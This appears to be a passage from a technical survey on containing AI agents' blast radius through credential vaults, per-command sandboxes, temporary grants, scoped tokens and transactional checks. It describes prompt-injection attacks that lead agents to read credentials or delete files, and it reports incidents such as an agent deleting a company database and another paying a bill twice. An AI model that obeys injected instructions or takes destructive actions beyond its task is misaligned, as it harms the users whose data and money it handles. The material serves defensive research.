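A developer who cannot reliably recognise harmful actions can still limit the damage they do, by giving the agent less to misuse or by making its actions easy to undo. Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage that a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. For any one kind of failure,

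expected harm = probability of failure × damage if it happens.

Better models and classifiers make harm less likely, but according to Anthropic, the possible damage keeps growing because people give agents more access as the agents become more capable. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier.

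Cutting the damage each failure can do by nine-tenths reduces expected harm as much as preventing nine out of ten failures. This doesn't require anyone to judge individual actions, though someone still has to decide in advance what access the agent needs.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

Anyone who copies a credential can use it elsewhere until its owner cancels it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a hosting service that originally ran the harness and the code the model wrote in the same container that held the credentials. To steal them, an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

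Anthropic considered narrowing what each key could do. It decided that this relied too heavily on assumptions about what Claude could not achieve with a limited key, since models keep improving. It therefore put the keys out of the sandbox's reach, using two methods:

- For Git, the service uses the key to copy the project while setting up the sandbox. It also configures the connection so that Claude can fetch and publish changes without handling the key.
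- For other tools, a vault outside the sandbox stores the keys. A proxy receives Claude's request with a token that identifies the session, gets the right key from the vault and calls the service.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in healthcare. A helper container next to each agent adds the keys to outgoing requests and limits the requests' destination, size and frequency. An audit had found keys in various start-up scripts and settings files, some of which any user of the machine could read.

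Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. Code in the sandbox made a successful request to GitHub that required a key. It then looked for the key in its environment settings, in its own request and in 12 common file locations, and contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive. The code never found the key, and all 16 checks had the expected result. The checks did not cover attempts to redirect requests or take over an approved server, so they give stronger evidence that the vault works as designed than that it withstands attack.

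A vault that keeps a key behind a proxy stops an attacker from taking the key, but the attacker can still use it through the proxy, including to delete data if the key allows that. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats on a scale up to 25. They judged that the vault reduced the threat from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the threat from connections with too much access only from 20 to 15.

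A vault would probably have kept the agent at PocketOS from finding its token. But if PocketOS had connected the agent to Railway through a proxy that used the same token, the agent could have deleted the database without seeing the token.

### Short-lived tokens and restricted folders

Cowork's virtual machine holds a session token instead of the user's credentials. The token has reduced rights, and revoking it does not affect the user's own access, so it is less valuable if stolen. These limits help less against an injected instruction, because the agent follows it while the token still works.

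Cowork has a setting that lets the agent write to a folder but not delete from it. This has a similar limit, because an agent that can write to a file can usually also replace its contents. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the shared folder. The company also warns developers to follow symbolic links before checking a path, as Systrace did.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a filesystem that shows which files a command read and changed, and lets the user or the agent undo the changes. When a command's effects are hard to predict, the user could review the result instead of approving the command beforehand. In the tidy-up, a user who noticed that the notes were missing could restore them.

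Undoing a change does not help if the agent has already read a secret and sent it to someone. The proposal therefore also includes file-path rules that control in advance which sensitive files the agent can access.

### Separate limits for each command

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a container for each one would cause noticeable delays. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that gives each command its own limits and does not require administrator rights. The sandbox makes each decision as soon as the necessary facts are available.

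| Decision | Where Sandlock makes it |
|---|---|
| Which folders the command may read or change | In the kernel, with Landlock |
| Which network ports it may use, if the server does not matter | In the kernel, with Landlock |
| Which system calls to forbid entirely | In the kernel, with seccomp |
| Which server it may connect to | In a supervisor process, while the command runs |
| Which kinds of web request it may send | In a local proxy, while the command runs |
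| Whether to keep its changes to files | In the supervisor, when the command ends |

For decisions at run time, seccomp pauses the system call and refers it to the supervisor, which is an outside process. Janus and Systrace also used an outside process. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to avoid the race conditions that Garfinkel described. For a connection, the supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself using that copy. If Sandlock cannot decide safely, it refuses the operation.

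Developers can add a function that tightens the limits while a command runs. For example, a script may need the network to install packages but not to test them, so the function can cut off the network when the test program starts. The function uses the program's name only to decide when to apply the network limit, which provides the protection.

Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different limits. One stage might read customer records without network access and pass only the totals to a second stage, which has network access but cannot open the records, even if an attacker controls it. But Sandlock does not check what passes between the stages, so an attacker who controls the first could hide records among the totals.

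Each stage can have limits on memory, processor time, open files and the number of processes. The supervisor enforces most of these by monitoring system calls. Wang and Zheng say that this is enough for accidents but that Linux's own resource controls are stronger against a program that tries to exhaust the machine.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same short command. The database program Redis ran within half a percent of its normal speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of its normal speed under Docker. However, the Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so we can learn little from it about how much run-time decisions slow a program. A short network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when the supervisor handled each message. The extra 35 microseconds are negligible for a call to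 a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

All ten simple checks of Sandlock's limits gave the expected result, but none involved a determined attacker. Commands run in Sandlock share the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng still recommend small virtual machines for running hostile code from many customers.

### Withdrawing access during a task

Agents often keep access for a whole task even though they need it for only one part. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which grants access temporarily. A contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later and which events end each grant. Unlike ActPlane, which lets an agent add restrictions, PORTICO lets an agent request more access, but only if the contract already allows the request.

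Suppose an agent has to add a time-limit setting to `api.py` and pass it on to `serialization.py`.

1. The agent starts with access to `api.py`, its tests and the program that runs them.
2. The agent tries to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract does not cover them.
3. The agent requests access to `serialization.py`. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for specific files and only during this grant.
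4. The agent edits the file and runs the tests, which pass.
5. PORTICO cancels the handles and refuses any later attempt to use them.

PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as a person's approval or the result of a test it ran itself, so the model cannot extend a grant by claiming that it still needs the file. Withdrawing a grant does not remove anything from the conversation, so the agent could still leak what it has already read.

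Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of withdrawing access by comparing PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same times but never ended them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. PORTICO also blocked all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle, while the other version blocked none. Any other result would have indicated a bug, so these tests confirm that the mechanism works but do not measure how often agents misuse old access.

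The limits kept agents from completing some tasks. With the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, agents completed 161 of 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed allowlist. When they could not request more access, they completed only 21%. Some runs under PORTICO failed because the contract granted too little access. Agents completed all 14 tasks from real open-source projects without a violation even with unrestricted access, so that test shows only that PORTICO can work with real projects.

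For most of these tests, Santos-Grueiro counted violations using the same contracts that PORTICO enforced, so the counts cannot be used to detect a badly written contract. The study also did not measure how long contracts take to write. The time needed could be a serious obstacle for a coding agent that receives a new and vague request every few minutes.

### The same request with different permissions

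PORTICO can control only the tool calls that pass through it. The service that receives a request can apply its own limits, even if an attacker has misled the model. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured what such limits achieve after a model has chosen a harmful action.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, and hidden text leads the model to request the file's deletion. The model has already gone wrong, but the file still exists. For a request q and a set of permissions p,

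harm(q, p) = outside(q) × executed(q, p).

Here outside(q) is 1 if the request goes beyond the user's task and 0 otherwise, and executed(q, p) is 1 if the service carries out the request. Changing the permissions affects only the second factor.

Most studies run the model again for each defence they test. The model might choose to delete the file in one run and to read it in another, so chance could explain part of the difference in harm. Hagverdiyev let the model choose once, recorded the exact request and replayed it with four kinds of permission, restoring the same starting state each time:

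- a broad token that allows any action
- a token limited to the actions and resources the task needs
- a limited token that also requires proof that the sender holds a private key
- the same task limits, checked by Open Policy Agent

The 128 scenarios involved files, calendars, email and payments. Hagverdiyev ran each scenario ten times with each of five small models. The table counts the valid decisions the models made after reading the attacker's text.

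| Model | Valid decisions | Requests outside the task | Executed with the broad token | Executed with any limited permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

Of the 2,054 attempted harmful actions, 405 failed even with the broad token, so the limits prevented the other 1,649. The service refused none of the 2,463 requests that were within the task.

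Each comparison uses an identical request, so the difference must come from the service's permissions and not from a better choice by the model. Hagverdiyev points out that the zeros are unsurprising because the service had a correct list of what each task needed. The experiment does not test whether a developer could write such a list for an unfamiliar request. Requiring a private key made no difference, but it is meant to protect against stolen tokens, which these scenarios did not involve.

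A smaller test used six AgentDojo tasks. The benchmark recorded successful attacks in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with limited permissions. The agent completed only 5 of the runs with broad permissions and 6 of those with limited permissions, so the test is weak evidence about a capable agent.

Limits on actions and resources also do not prevent misuse of what they allow. In an earlier pilot, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice. The token allowed the payment but did not specify how many times the agent could make it.

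### Checking a whole task before its effects become real

A check that runs after several steps have been recorded can catch harm that arises from those steps together. Databases have long used transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. Its transactions can cover a task with many tool calls, whereas Tether decides whether to keep the effects of each command.

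In their main example, an agent investigates a failure in a company's software and reports it to colleagues:

1. The agent reads the software's logs, which contain a secret key. Cordon opens a transaction and records the logs as a source.
2. The agent summarises the logs, and Cordon records that the summary depends on them.
3. The agent writes a note about the repair. Cordon saves the note in a private version of the workspace, where the agent can read it, and leaves the real folder unchanged.
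4. The agent sends a message on Slack, but Cordon holds it in an outbox.
5. Cordon checks the file changes, the message, the sources of the data and the user's permissions together.
6. If everything passes, Cordon applies the changes and sends the message. Otherwise it discards both. It can also hold a single action for the user to approve.

Each tool call in this example is reasonable by itself, but the message is based on logs that contain a secret. Cordon can detect this even if the summary does not repeat the key verbatim.

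Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. This comparison favours Cordon, because the researchers designed the workflows around risks that a transaction can reveal and adapted the other defences themselves.

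In one of the workflows, a command deleted many files from a permitted folder, and Cordon stopped it because the number of files exceeded a threshold. The tidy-up deletes only three files, so it would probably pass that check, and the interview notes would be lost.

Cordon did not noticeably reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. The success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a selection of customer-service tasks, and 100% in both cases on a selection of command-line tasks. On the risky workflows, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the user approved every flagged action. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the user rejected them, because the agent stopped sooner.

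The researchers also tested recovery after an agent's mistake by running each of five prepared failures three times. Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and work could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Resetting the project with Git and removing new files worked in 12 trials and failed in the other three because Git did not restore certain file permissions.

Cordon can only delay effects that pass through it. If it cannot identify a tool's effects, it either rejects the tool or records that the tool has acted outside the transaction. It also copies most of the workspace before running a command, so commands start more slowly in large projects.

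### What nobody can take back

Once Cordon has sent an email, it cannot undo what the recipient learns from reading it. Chen and colleagues therefore promise only that Cordon can reverse changes to local files and settings it controls. The table shows how this distinction applies to some common actions.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a local file | Cordon can discard the deletion | The user can restore the file only if a copy exists |
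| Sending an email | Cordon can hold it | The sender can only send a correction |
| Paying a bill | Cordon can hold it | A refund may return the money |
| Buying a non-refundable ticket | Cordon can hold it | The money is lost |
| Sending out a secret key | Cordon can block it | The owner can replace the key, but not undo its use |

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel but not the flight.

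Even a successful reversal may not undo an action's consequences. For example, a supplier may act on a company's offer before the company withdraws it. Waiting is not always possible either, because an agent negotiating for a user must make an offer to learn how the other side will react.

Sometimes an agent gets no confirmation that an action happened. Suppose it submits a payment for an invoice and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it treats the invoice as paid, the invoice may remain unpaid, and if it requests a refund, it may get back money it never paid. The payment service can solve this by letting the agent check the result, or by giving each payment an identifier and ignoring repeats.

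Few agents can rely on such help. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools from the official registry of MCP servers. Many tools include standard labels, but these give only rough hints about a call's effects. The labels cannot fully express any of the guarantees that the researchers consider necessary.

The service that stores the data is often in the best position to make an action reversible. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, which left a person no realistic chance to intervene. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay, which would help regardless of why the agent made the request.

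### Do command rules matter if the environment is disposable?

Some researchers who design agents for security testing argued in 2026 that if an agent's environment is disposable, detailed rules about commands slow the agent down for a limited gain in security. In their design, the agent's commands run in a temporary environment that contains nothing sensitive. All traffic from the environment passes through a proxy outside it, and neither the model nor the commands can change the proxy's rules. If the agent deletes every file, the developer can create a new environment. The researchers accept that other situations may also call for operating-system restrictions inside the environment.

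This argument is convincing for some jobs, such as testing a public software package on a fresh machine. But useful agents often need valuable data or have to produce lasting effects. Anthropic says that with the temporary containers in claude.ai, the possible damage is minimal, "but so is the ceiling" on what Claude can do. Wang and Zheng also observe that a legitimate step often requires private data, untrusted content and outside communication at the same time.

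A developer can delete a coding agent's container, but will want to keep and run the code the agent wrote in it. This can be dangerous. Pillar Security found that trusted programs outside the sandbox ran files that agents had written inside it.

Command rules are no more reliable when an agent needs valuable data, however, because an agent barred from using `rm` can still delete files with Python. Restricting access to the folder, or copying it before the agent starts, would protect the interview notes from both. Command rules are more useful for controlling the order of an agent's work. ActPlane, for example, requires the tests to pass before a commit.
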